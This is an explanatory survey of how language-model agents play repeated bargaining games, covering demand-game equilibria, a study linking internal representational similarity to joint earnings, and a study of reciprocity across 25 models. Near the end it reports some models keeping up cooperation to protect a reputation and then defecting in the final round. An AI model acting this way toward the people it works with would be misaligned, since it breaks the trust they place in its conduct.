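# Repeated bargaining between language-model agents and the conventions they reach

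## The demand game, its repetition and how a language model plays it

Repeated bargaining between language-model agents is a young field of research. In its experiments, two or more language models (programs trained to continue text and then to answer requests) divide points, money or goods over several rounds. Most of the games come from economics, where people have played them in laboratories for decades. Researchers want to know which divisions the models settle on, how a model responds to a greedy partner, and how often both sides end with nothing. These questions have practical interest because people increasingly use such models as agents that act for them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mentions budget allocation, shared computing and negotiations over common resources as settings where several agents would shape one outcome. *Normative Disagreement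 as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* raises the concern that separately trained systems may follow incompatible norms for solving a bargaining problem.

### The game and its equilibria

The demand game is bargaining without conversation. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a fixed total, neither knowing what the other will demand. If the two demands fit within the total, each player gets what they demanded. If they exceed it, both get nothing. Economists also call it the Nash demand game, after the mathematician John Nash, or divide-a-dollar. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has language models play it with a total of 100 tokens. In that version, players who demand 40 and 50 get those amounts and the remaining 10 are wasted, while players who demand 50 and 51 get nothing. Some later versions ration the total when the demands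 exceed it, instead of giving both players nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only his own. Suppose the players demand 70 and 30. If the first player raises his demand to 71, the sum passes 100 and he gets nothing; if he lowers it to 69, he gets 69 instead of 70. The same holds for the second player at 30. This reasoning applies to any two demands that add up to exactly 100, so every such pair is an equilibrium. At 100 and 0, the second player gets 0 whatever he demands, because any positive demand pushes the sum past 100.

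Pairs of demands that sum to less than 100 are not equilibria, since either player could have asked for the remainder as well. Most pairs that sum to more than 100 are not equilibria either. With demands of 70 and 60, the player who demanded 60 could have demanded 30 and received it instead of zero. The exception is the pair in which both players demand 100. Neither can gain by changing their demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim, so both can keep receiving zero without either making a mistake. If players may demand any whole number from 0 to 100, the game therefore has 101 equilibria in which the demands sum to exactly 100 and one in which both players receive nothing.

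That last equilibrium depends on which demands the rules allow. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) describes a version in which demands range from 1 to one less than the total. If the total is 100, a player facing a demand of 99 can still claim 1, so deadlock is no longer an equilibrium.

In other equilibria, the players choose their demands at random. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gives the example of two players who both mix between 30 and 70. A demand of 30 always succeeds and earns 30 points. A demand of 70 succeeds only if the partner names 30, so the two demands earn the same on average when the partner names 30 with probability 3/7. Both players then name 70 in (4/7)², or about 33 per cent, of the games and get nothing. In about 18 per cent, both name 30 and leave 40 points unclaimed. On average they collect 60 of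 the 100 points between them, and the missing 40 are a fair measure of what two competent players lose when they have no shared expectation about who gets the larger part.

### Why the players need a convention

A player who understands all this still does not know what to demand, because the right demand is whatever the other player leaves over, and the other player faces the same problem. A convention would help both. This is a division, or a rule for dividing, that each player follows because they expect the other to follow it. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis identified conventions with the equilibria of a coordination problem in which nobody randomises, and the part of his account that later work kept is that such solutions are arbitrary, meaning that another would have worked as well.

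Bargaining conventions can be arbitrary even though the players care which one they reach, whereas drivers mostly don't mind which side of the road they settle on. In the demand game, the player who gets 30 under a 70–30 convention would prefer almost any other, and he keeps to it only because demanding more than 30 would leave him with nothing. A convention can therefore be stable even if a player resents it. It can also be a rule over time, such as taking turns with the larger share.

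The usual candidate is the equal split. If nothing distinguishes the players, a theory that gives one of them more needs a reason for favouring that player. Rasmusen notes that 50–50 is the only symmetric exact split and also the game's focal point, the option that stands out to both players without discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points with pure coordination games, in which all equilibria give everyone the same payoff. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, he supposed that the incidental details that draw people to one option in those games would also help them agree in tacit bargaining, where their interests conflict and they cannot communicate. In 1950 Nash derived a unique division from four axioms. Rasmusen points out that when players with the same tastes divide a sum of money, two of the axioms are enough to give the equal split: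 no money is wasted, and swapping the players' labels changes nothing.

These arguments reach a symmetric result because they assume symmetry. Rasmusen's own model is meant to avoid this by letting each player choose how tough to be. Toughness raises a player's share but also the risk that the talks break down. The player with the larger share loses more in a breakdown, so he has less reason than his opponent to get tougher, and the shares are in equilibrium only when they are equal. This result requires the risk of breakdown to rise gradually with toughness. In the demand game the risk jumps, because against a demand of 50, demanding 50 is safe but demanding 51 leaves both players with nothing. This jump is why the game has so many unequal equilibria.

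In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf (2018) treats the solutions of bargaining problems as conventions that come from experience and focal points, rather than looking for a single rational answer. He uses a simple model of learning to show that agents can arrive at a variety of conventions in the same problem. Two are likely to stand out, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff. They differ whenever a unit of the good is worth more to one player than to the other, and equal gains then tend to prevail. The two coincide in most of the point games that language models play.

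### Ten rounds against a player who insists on 70

In a repeated game, the same two players play the same game for several rounds, with a new amount to divide each time. As Guy and colleagues describe it, both players choose their demands without communicating, then announce them, and the rules determine the rewards. The next round then begins, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds that both players know in advance. Each demand affects the payoff of the current round and also gives the other player information to use in the next.

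Suppose two players divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. One demands 70 every round. The other starts by demanding 50, so the demands sum to 120 and neither gets anything. After *k* such rounds, the second player asks for 30 from then on. The first player ends with 70(10 − *k*) points and the second with 30(10 − *k*). Joint efficiency in the table is the two players' combined reward as a share of the highest possible.

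| Lost rounds (*k*) | Insister | Partner | Joint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 100% |
| 1 | 630 | 270 | 90% |
| 2 | 560 | 240 | 80% |
| 3 | 490 | 210 | 70% |
| 5 | 350 | 150 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The insister would have earned 500 by asking for 50 in every round. If he insists on 70 and the partner yields after *k* lost rounds, he earns 70(10 − *k*), which exceeds 500 only if *k* is at most 2. If the partner holds out for three rounds, the insister earns 490, less than from an even split.

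Each time the partner refuses, he loses 30 points and the insister loses 70. He gains from this only if it changes what the insister does. If the insister comes down to 50 after *k* lost rounds, the partner ends with 50(10 − *k*), which beats the 300 he would have had by yielding at once as long as *k* is three or less. Both players can therefore have good reason to hold out, each hoping the other is about to give in. Rasmusen describes a model by Abreu and Gul in which even a small chance that a player is a bull-headed type who never backs down makes reasonable players unsure when to concede, and agreement may come only after delay.

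More generally, over *n* rounds a demand of *d* earns more than a steady 50 only if the number of lost rounds, *k*, is less than *n*(1 − 50/*d*). Over five rounds, an agent that insists on 70 can lose only one round and still come out ahead. Over ten rounds, it can lose one if it demands 60 and four if it demands 90. But a higher demand also gives the partner more reason to resist, so the highest demand isn't necessarily the safest. Over ten rounds, a partner left with 10 points a round gains by resisting for up to seven rounds if that brings the demand down to 50, while a partner left with 40 gains by resisting for only one.

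A known final round matters less in this game than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, so both have a reason to defect in the last round, and cooperation can unravel backwards from there. In the demand game, a 50–50 split is an equilibrium of the last round taken by itself. A player who expects his partner to demand 50 gains nothing by demanding more, even when no punishment can follow.

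### Repeated games and multi-turn negotiations

Experiments with language models also use multi-turn negotiation, which is easy to confuse with repetition. The parties exchange several offers and messages to try to agree on a single division or price. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes both the demand game and an alternating-offers game of this sort, in which players take turns proposing how to split an amount that shrinks with delay.

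The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the game of alternating offers in 1982. With fully rational players, the first proposal succeeds because the responder knows there will be less to divide by the time he can make his own. If each rejection reduces the value by a tenth for both players, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 per cent. These players never carry out the threat of delay, whereas players in a repeated demand game often learn what the other will accept only by losing rounds.

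Similar-looking failures have different consequences in a repeated demand game and in a negotiation over a single deal. In a ten-round demand game, each round has its own payoff, so two rounds of incompatible demands forfeit a fifth of the surplus, the gain that exists only if the parties agree. In a negotiation, two rejected offers may forfeit nothing if the parties later reach a deal, but an impasse forfeits the whole surplus. A party can also withdraw or improve an offer before anyone is bound by it, whereas a demand takes effect as soon as both players have named theirs. Either format can include cheap talk, which consists of non-binding messages sent before a decision that have no direct effect on payoffs.

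### What theory and human players lead one to expect

Young's *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) is the standard account of how a bargaining convention could arise without anyone designing it. Members of two populations repeatedly meet to play the demand game. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) summarises the players' behaviour as giving the best reply to the recent history of play and looking no further ahead. If the other side has recently been asking for 70, the best reply is 30, and this adds another 30 to the record that the other side will consult. Any exact split can sustain itself in this way. Occasional random errors dislodge some splits more easily than others. When the two populations have the same tastes and equally good access to the record, the equal split lasts longest. Vanderschraaf objects that the process approaches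 its long-run limits very slowly. Young's result is therefore a weak guide to what a single pair will do in five or ten rounds.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull asked what happens if some agents are clever enough to respond to the reply they expect from the others. A player who insists on 70 does something similar, ignoring the partner's past demands of 50 and counting on the partner to adjust.

For human players, the closest benchmark is *On the Origin of Convention* (Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues, 1995), which reports fourteen sessions with 172 students at Texas A&M University. The students chose among three divisions of a dollar: 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60. If two players chose the same division, they received it; otherwise both got nothing. This is stricter than the demand game, because claims that add up to less than a dollar also pay nothing. Each of the two sessions of the plain game matched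 seven students in one role with seven in the other over 45 periods. In the last five periods, all 70 pairings across both sessions split the dollar equally. The students hardly needed to learn this, since 55 of 70 choices in the first five periods of the first session were already for the equal split. Van Huyck and colleagues thought the students might have brought the convention with them from the larger community.

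Equal division almost disappeared in the other twelve sessions after a small change to the payoffs. A player who claimed 60 cents now received 30 cents if the choices failed to match, which made 60 the safe claim. In four of these sessions the students had no fixed roles, and no convention emerged. Each student kept one role in the other eight, and five of those developed unequal conventions, with one side taking 60 cents and the other 40. In one such session, average earnings per period were 36 cents on one side and 50 on the other. The two sides had the same options and payoffs and differed only in the label of their role. In experiments with language models, a label such as "Player 1" may therefore affect the outcome, and a high rate of equal splits in a plain demand game may not persist if the payoffs for failing to match change.

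The students met an anonymous partner in every period. Van Huyck and colleagues reserve the word "convention" for communities whose members meet this way, and speak of precedent when a fixed pair relies on its own shared past. Others are less strict, such as Freeborn (2022), who in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games* places a model of just two agents learning to bargain within research on the evolution of social conventions. Most experiments with language models also keep one pair together, so the players, unlike the students, have a reason to build a reputation.

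### How a language model takes part

A language model plays such a game only through text. In each round, the experimenter's program sends it a prompt containing the rules, a record of the rounds so far and a question about its current demand. The program extracts the number from the reply, compares it with the other model's number and adds the result to the record. Neither prompt may contain the other model's current choice, so that the moves stay simultaneous. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), for instance, both models choose in round *r* after seeing rounds 1 to *r* − 1, and the program scores the round only after both have replied.

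A model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, do not change during play. Researchers who train models on bargaining games update the weights between games. Within a game, the model can adapt only by using the text it can see. If the experimenter left out the record of earlier rounds, the model would be in the same position in round eight as in round one, and could neither punish a greedy demand nor return a generous one. The artificial bargainer of Guy and colleagues counts how its opponent has reacted to each of its demands, updates the counts after every round, and turns them into probabilities for the next reaction. A language model has no such tally unless it works one out from the record each time.

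The contents of the record are therefore part of the experiment. Huynh and colleagues showed their models every past contribution but no running total, so a model that needed the sum had to compute it. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had models play five rounds of divide-a-dollar and showed each player the other's choice and reasoning after every round. A player that sees why its partner asked for 60 may learn whether the partner would settle for less, which it couldn't learn from the number alone.

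The rest of the prompt matters too. In the game Huynh and colleagues studied, six players contribute to a common pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target they may lose what they have kept. This is not a demand game, but it has an obvious equal share, and the standard prompt contained two hints at it. Four of the five models contributed roughly that share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although contributing could then only lower their own payoff. More neutral wording did not change this, but telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced the zero-risk contributions for most of them.

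The same ambiguity applies to a demand of 50 in the first round. It may reflect a calculation about the partner, or a habit from training text, in which people usually divide things in half. Self-play, in which a model meets a copy of itself, cannot separate the two, because two copies with a fixed habit of demanding 50 will reach full efficiency without adapting. A partner with a fixed script is more informative. If a program demands 70 in all ten rounds whatever the model does, the model's best reply is to demand 30 every round, which earns 300 points. A model that keeps demanding 50 earns nothing. The model cannot know at the outset that the program will never move, so it would be reasonable to resist for a few rounds, but not for all ten. Huynh and colleagues ran tests of this type in their own game, and no model consistently chose the reply with the highest payoff. When asked separately,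 several models could identify which of two strategies had the higher expected payoff at a given level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

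## Five rounds of divide-a-dollar between 23 open-weight models

Self-play reveals little about whether a model adapts, so it helps to see the same model with many partners. Potter and colleagues had 23 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, each play divide-a-dollar with every other model and with a copy of itself. That makes 276 pairs, 23 in self-play and 253 in cross-play. The models come from eight families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Falcon, Phi, Mistral, OLMo and OpenAI's gpt-oss) and have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each pair played at least four games of five rounds, for a total of at least 5,520 rounds across all pairs. Potter and colleagues presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

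The opening prompt explained the payoffs, told the model to maximise the money it received, and asked for a sentence of explanation followed by a demand. It described the partner only as another player and did not mention later rounds. As far as the model could tell, the game would be played once, so it had no reason to build a reputation with its first demand. After each round the model saw the partner's demand and explanation, its own payment and its total so far. It was never told which round would be the last, so it could not work out how many rounds it could lose by insisting on a demand and still gain overall.

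The prompt also did not say that the partner would read the explanation. From the second round on, a model could have worked this out and used the explanation to send non-binding messages, such as announcing its next demand.

### Two rounds between Phi and Gemma

Potter and colleagues print two rounds between Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with 1 billion.

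| Round | Phi demands | Gemma demands | Sum | Phi gets | Gemma gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 2 | $0.45 | $0.75 | $1.20 | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Total | | | | $0.40 | $0.50 | $1.10 |

The pair collected 90 cents of a possible two dollars, a joint efficiency of 45 per cent. They left ten cents unclaimed in the first round and lost the whole dollar in the second because their claims totalled more than a dollar.

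Phi demanded 40 cents in the first round, explaining that both players might ask for the whole dollar, so it would ask for less and leave the other player some room. Gemma demanded 50 cents and gave no reason. In the second round Phi decided to ask for slightly more without going over the total. It demanded 45 cents, which would have been safe if Gemma had repeated its demand. Gemma instead asked for 75 cents, again without a reason, which would have put the total over a dollar even if Phi had stayed at 40 cents.

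If Phi had repeated its demand of 40 cents, Gemma's best reply would have been 60. But Phi raised its demand by five cents, so a demand of 60 would still have failed. The unclaimed ten cents gave both players a reason to demand more, but they couldn't both take all of it. Modest demands in the first round can lead to incompatible demands in the second, even if neither is especially large.

After the clash, Phi wrote that it should reassess its strategy. If it expected Gemma to demand 75 cents again, its best reply was to demand 25 cents. The example ends before Phi's next demand, so it doesn't show whether Phi gave way.

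### How alike two models are inside

Potter and colleagues asked whether a measurement taken before play could predict how well a pair of models would do. They took the idea from neuroscience. People whose brains respond similarly to the same film or story are more likely to become friends, and synchrony between brains is associated with better cooperation.

Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by how similar different texts' representations are to one another within each model. If both models give similar representations to two sentences about football and a very different one to a sentence about tax, the models count as similar. CKA doesn't compare the lists number by number, because they may differ in length and the tenth number in one has no particular connection with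 the tenth in the other.

In symbols, let *K*(*a*, *b*) measure how close texts *a* and *b* are in the first model, after subtracting the average representation, and let *L*(*a*, *b*) do the same for the second. Then

CKA = Σ *K*(*a*, *b*) *L*(*a*, *b*) / √(Σ *K*(*a*, *b*)² × Σ *L*(*a*, *b*)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the same texts lie close together in both models.

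Potter and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and averaged the scores. Even a model compared with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. On 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the highest score was 0.92, for Phi-4 and its copy. The lowest was 0.106, for the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, even though models of one family usually resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders.

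They repeated the measurement with three other sets of texts: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and questions that test truthfulness (TruthfulQA). None of these measurements involved the game, and the models did not know which model their partner was or how similar it was to them.

### What similarity predicts

A plain correlation between similarity and earnings would mislead, because some models may do well or badly with any partner, and each model appears in 23 pairs. Potter and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own adjustment:

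earnings = α + β × similarity + *u* + *v* + error.

Here *u* and *v* are the adjustments for the two models. The slope β measures whether similar partners earn more together than expected from each model's usual earnings.

For WikiText, the slope was $0.44 over five rounds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $0.21 to $0.67. Predicted earnings at a similarity of zero were $1.47 per player, so a full unit of similarity raises predicted earnings by 29.9 per cent. The increase was 15.3 per cent with GSM8K, 16.2 per cent with MATH and 13.7 per cent with TruthfulQA. All four estimates are statistically significant, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The result also held when Potter and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, from 0.7 to 0.3, with a WikiText slope of $0.47.

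No two pairs differ by a full unit, however. Between the least and the most similar pair, the fitted line rises from about $1.52 to $1.87 per player, an increase of 24 per cent, or seven cents a round.

Five equal splits would give each player $2.50. On the fitted line, the least similar pairs earned 61 per cent of the possible total and the most similar pairs earned 75 per cent. The least similar pairs did hardly better than the players in Rasmusen's example who choose at random between 30 and 70. Even the most similar pairs fell 63 cents per player short of $2.50, a larger gap than the 36 cents between them and the least similar pairs. Van Huyck's students had no such shortfall by the end of the plain version of their game, though they had only three divisions to choose from and far more practice.

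The effect was much weaker in the study's beauty contest game, in which each of two players picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores higher the closer it is to two-thirds of the average of both numbers. A full unit of similarity raised scores in this game by only 3.4 to 4.7 per cent. Potter and colleagues attribute this to the game's single equilibrium, in which both players choose 0. A player who has worked this out does not need to have anything in common with the partner, whereas in divide-a-dollar the players must settle on one of many equilibria. The comparison fits the idea that similarity helps players choose a convention, but it is not a clean test because the predicted score in the beauty contest was already about 419 out of 500 at zero similarity, which left less room for improvement.

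### What earnings leave open

Total earnings over five rounds don't show whether players demanded too much or too little. An average of $1.50 per player could come from three equal splits and two clashes, or from five rounds in which both players demanded 30 cents and left 40 cents unclaimed. The first pair needs to ask for less when their demands clash, while the second needs to ask for more. Phi and Gemma lost money in both ways within two rounds.

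The average also doesn't show how often successful pairs split the money equally, because a pair that settles on 70–30 averages the same $2.50 per player. A low average is still good evidence that many models failed to reach any efficient convention.

It is also unclear whether a model failed to cooperate or failed to understand. In the beauty contest example that Potter and colleagues print, Llama-3.2-11B chose 50 and its partner chose 0, but Llama gave the average as 50 instead of 25 and so got its own score wrong. A model that makes such mistakes may demand too much in divide-a-dollar without trying to get a larger share. A scripted partner could help to distinguish the two. A study by fellows of MATS, a research training programme, took a similar approach in a different setting, automating one side of the communication between agents to separate failures of cooperation from failures of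 competence. It found that explicit protocols doubled the performance of the less competent models, while small incentives to share helped those that cooperated weakly.

### Do similar models simply make similar demands?

Potter and colleagues tested whether the result arises because similar models behave alike. They added the absolute gap between the two models' demands to the regression. Similarity still had a significant effect (0.435, p < .001), but the gap did not (−0.020, p = .281). They concluded that similar behaviour does not drive the result.

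The test rules out less than this suggests, because the gap is a poor guide to what a pair earns:

| Demands | Gap | Combined payment |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 and $0.50 | $0 | $1.00 |
| $0.75 and $0.75 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.50 and $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| $0.50 and $0.60 | $0.10 | $0 |
| $0.70 and $0.30 | $0.40 | $1.00 |

Payments depend only on the sum of the demands, so similarity between models can raise earnings only by affecting what they demand. The control rules out closeness of demands as the explanation, but similar models may still be more likely to make compatible demands, for instance because both tend to ask for half.

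It is also unclear whether similar models adjust to each other better or just start with compatible habits. The regression cannot separate these explanations because it uses the total over all five rounds, but comparing the rounds would help. In the first round, neither model has seen its partner play, so any advantage for similar pairs would have to come from habit. If the advantage appeared only later, adaptation would be the more likely cause.

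Differences in general ability do not explain the effect either. Potter and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. When they included the difference in MMLU scores in the regression, the slope for similarity was 0.452, and the score difference had no significant effect (p = .656).

The researchers also checked whether similarity predicts outcomes only because it reflects simpler facts about a pair of models. For the four cooperative games combined, they controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family or used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model), and for any difference in size. Similarity was the strongest predictor. Identity and family were also significant at a temperature of 0.7 but not at 0.3, so their role is less certain.

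### Early layers and the question of cause

When Potter and colleagues measured similarity separately in the early, middle and late thirds of the layers, the slopes for divide-a-dollar were 0.600, 0.287 and 0.142. The early layers also had the largest slope in the other cooperative games. Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared basic grasp of words and their meanings matters, rather than the more abstract processing in later layers.

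This reading deserves some caution because the early slope is about twice the middle one but its confidence interval is also about twice as wide, so the evidence that each slope differs from zero is about equally strong. A slope per unit also depends on how much the scores vary. If pairs differ little in their early layers, a steep slope there may correspond to a modest difference in earnings. The late layers do look less important on either count.

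The larger difficulty is that Potter and colleagues compared existing models and did not change any model's representations. Models with similar representations may also share training data, from which they could learn similar ideas of a fair share. Similarity would then predict earnings without causing them. Potter and colleagues describe similarity as an indicator of features of training that are hard to observe, and propose altering models' internal activity directly in future work.

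The Gemma models are a particular worry because they bear little resemblance to most other models and take part in 86 of the 276 pairs. The regression's adjustments for individual models account for a general tendency to earn less, but not for a habit that works badly with some partners and well with others. Repeating the regression without the Gemma models would show how much of the slope depends on that family.

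Experimenters can more easily vary what they tell models about their partner. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. The players in divide-a-dollar received no such signal, so this is a different mechanism. In a resource-sharing game with conversation, some mixed pairs do better than copies of one model, so similarity is not always an advantage.

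The models are also small by the standards of 2026. All of them date from 2024 or 2025, 11 of the 23 have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and only two have more than 30 billion. The study uses small models partly because computing CKA requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers of larger, closed commercial models do not normally give to outsiders. The larger models' demands, however, are easy to record from their replies.

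## Demands and reciprocity across 25 models from seven developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a preprint by Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University, reports how 25 models played 38 games from experimental economics, including the demand game with 100 tokens. The models, many of them closed and commercial, come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

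Most of the games last ten rounds, and the models see the full record of earlier moves and payoffs. The prompt also states the total number of rounds and the current round number, whereas Potter and colleagues' models were not told how long they would play. Two-option games label the options with neutral letters such as J and F, which the program shuffles so that a model's bias toward a particular word or position does not distort the results.

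Affonso used two designs. In the first, 16 mostly cheaper models each played every other model in the group, a copy of itself and a set of fixed programs, with five trials for each combination. The second covered nine frontier models: Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus in versions 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial, so they played only the fixed programs, once per combination.

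Affonso's trial counts are inconsistent. He gives 54,560 trials for the first design but only 51,906 for both designs together. His counts for individual models sum to 51,906, with 47,969 for the 16 cheaper models and 3,937 for the frontier models, so 54,560 may be the number he planned. A complete design would also give each of the 16 models the same number of trials, but he lists 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, so some combinations probably had fewer than five trials.

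### What the models demand

In the demand game, the Anthropic models ask for 32 to 41 per cent of the total on average. Two players who each demand that much stay within the 100 tokens available but leave 18 to 36 of them unclaimed.

However, nobody observed this loss. The percentages are averages over rounds and opponents, and an average of 41 can come from ten demands of 41 or from seven demands of 50 and three of 20. The four frontier Claude models also played only against fixed programs. A model that yields to a program demanding a large share will have a low average, even if it would ask an equal partner for half.

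Average demands in cross-play range from 32 to 51 per cent. Affonso writes that OpenAI's newest models demand more than Anthropic's but gives no figures for them.

Affonso does not report how often demands clashed, what the pairs earned or how demands changed from round to round, so it is unclear whether the models learned to claim the tokens they had left over, as Phi tried to do against Gemma. He also ran five rounds of the alternating-offers game but reports no separate results for it. He says the public dataset contains the choices from every round, so others should be able to work out both sets of missing results.

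Affonso concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate and its demands in bargaining are unrelated, but his evidence is thin. He says that a model with a cooperation rate of 70 per cent does not demand less, and cites the narrow range of demands in cross-play. But none of the 16 models in cross-play cooperated more than 56.8 per cent of the time, so that range does not cover models with rates near 70 per cent. He gives no correlation between the two measures, and when he discusses OpenAI's newest models, he links higher demands with low cooperation in at least some cases.

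The payoffs give a better reason to expect a weak link between demands and reciprocity. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but no demand in the demand game is best against every partner. A model that plays only for its own points could defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and still ask for half in the demand game.

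### Responses to the partner's last move

Affonso measured reciprocity by calculating how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected. He calls the second rate forgiveness. The table gives both rates for six models and the number of rounds used to calculate forgiveness.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Rounds after defection |
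|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 |

These profiles pool results from four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about contributing to a common fund and three other social dilemmas, rather than from bargaining. In one of the last three, each player takes up to 50 units from a common stock, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. With two players, this amounts to a demand game over 70 units, but the pooled rates don't show its results separately.

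Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its partner does. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperate after fewer than 3 per cent of defections. He compares them with grim trigger, a strategy that defects for the rest of the game once its partner defects.

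For the frontier models, this distinction depends on very few rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, and GPT-4.1 after 3 of 195. GPT-4.1's rate is below the threshold for a grudge-holder, but Affonso groups it with the Claude models.

A low forgiveness rate is also poor evidence of a grudge. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have a rate of zero, because neither cooperates straight after a defection. When the partner starts cooperating again, tit-for-tat does too, but grim trigger keeps defecting. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at the model's own last move as well as the partner's.

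In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round to five models and asked for their next move, 50 times per outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected after cooperating with a partner that had defected, but it always cooperated after both had defected. Affonso's forgiveness rate would average these two opposite responses. GPT-4o followed grim trigger and cooperated only after mutual cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in only 1 of 50 trials after defecting against a cooperative partner, but in 21 of 50 after mutual defection.

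The two studies disagree about Llama 3.3 70B. Affonso found that it cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, a pattern that he says matches no known strategy and that a partner could exploit by defecting. In Pal and colleagues' tests, the same model showed ordinary reciprocity with some generosity. It cooperated in 99 of the 100 trials in which its partner had just cooperated. After its partner defected, it cooperated in 13 of 50 trials if it had itself cooperated and in 28 of 50 if it had also defected.

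The prompts may explain part of the difference. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter without an explanation and mentioned only "several rounds", whereas Affonso announced the number of rounds. Pooling Affonso's ten games could also matter, because one of them is about going to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of the players go. In that game, a player who expects the others to repeat their last move should do the opposite of what they did, which would look like the reverse of reciprocity. Llama's rates in the prisoner's dilemma alone would show whether the odd pattern remains without pooling.

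Even the clear profiles are little help in predicting how a model would respond to a greedy demand, because a player gives up so little by retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who expects another defection gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 defected after more than 95 per cent of defections, but this was also the reply that earned more in that round. A player who holds out against a demand of 70 gives up 30 tokens a round, just as a player who refuses a low offer in an ultimatum game gives up the offer. A model that retaliates reliably in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore still give in to a greedy demand.

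### The last of ten rounds

Retaliation is impossible after the final round, and the models know in advance which round that is. The table shows how often six frontier models cooperated in selected rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
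| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and in 41 in round ten, so the approaching end made no visible difference. Its cooperation rate had fallen earlier, from 100 per cent in round one to 71 per cent in round two. That drop is consistent with a model that reciprocates and has some partners programmed to defect, so its defections in 43 per cent of final rounds may include retaliation against those partners. Affonso reports that human players typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of final rounds.

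Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and in none in round ten. Affonso compares this with a 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates to protect a reputation and takes advantage of it at the end. GPT-4.1 behaved in nearly the same way, so the pattern isn't specific to Google's models. The drop in the final round also lowers both models' overall reciprocity rates, so Gemini 3 Pro must have returned cooperation more often in earlier rounds than its overall rate of 77.5 per cent.

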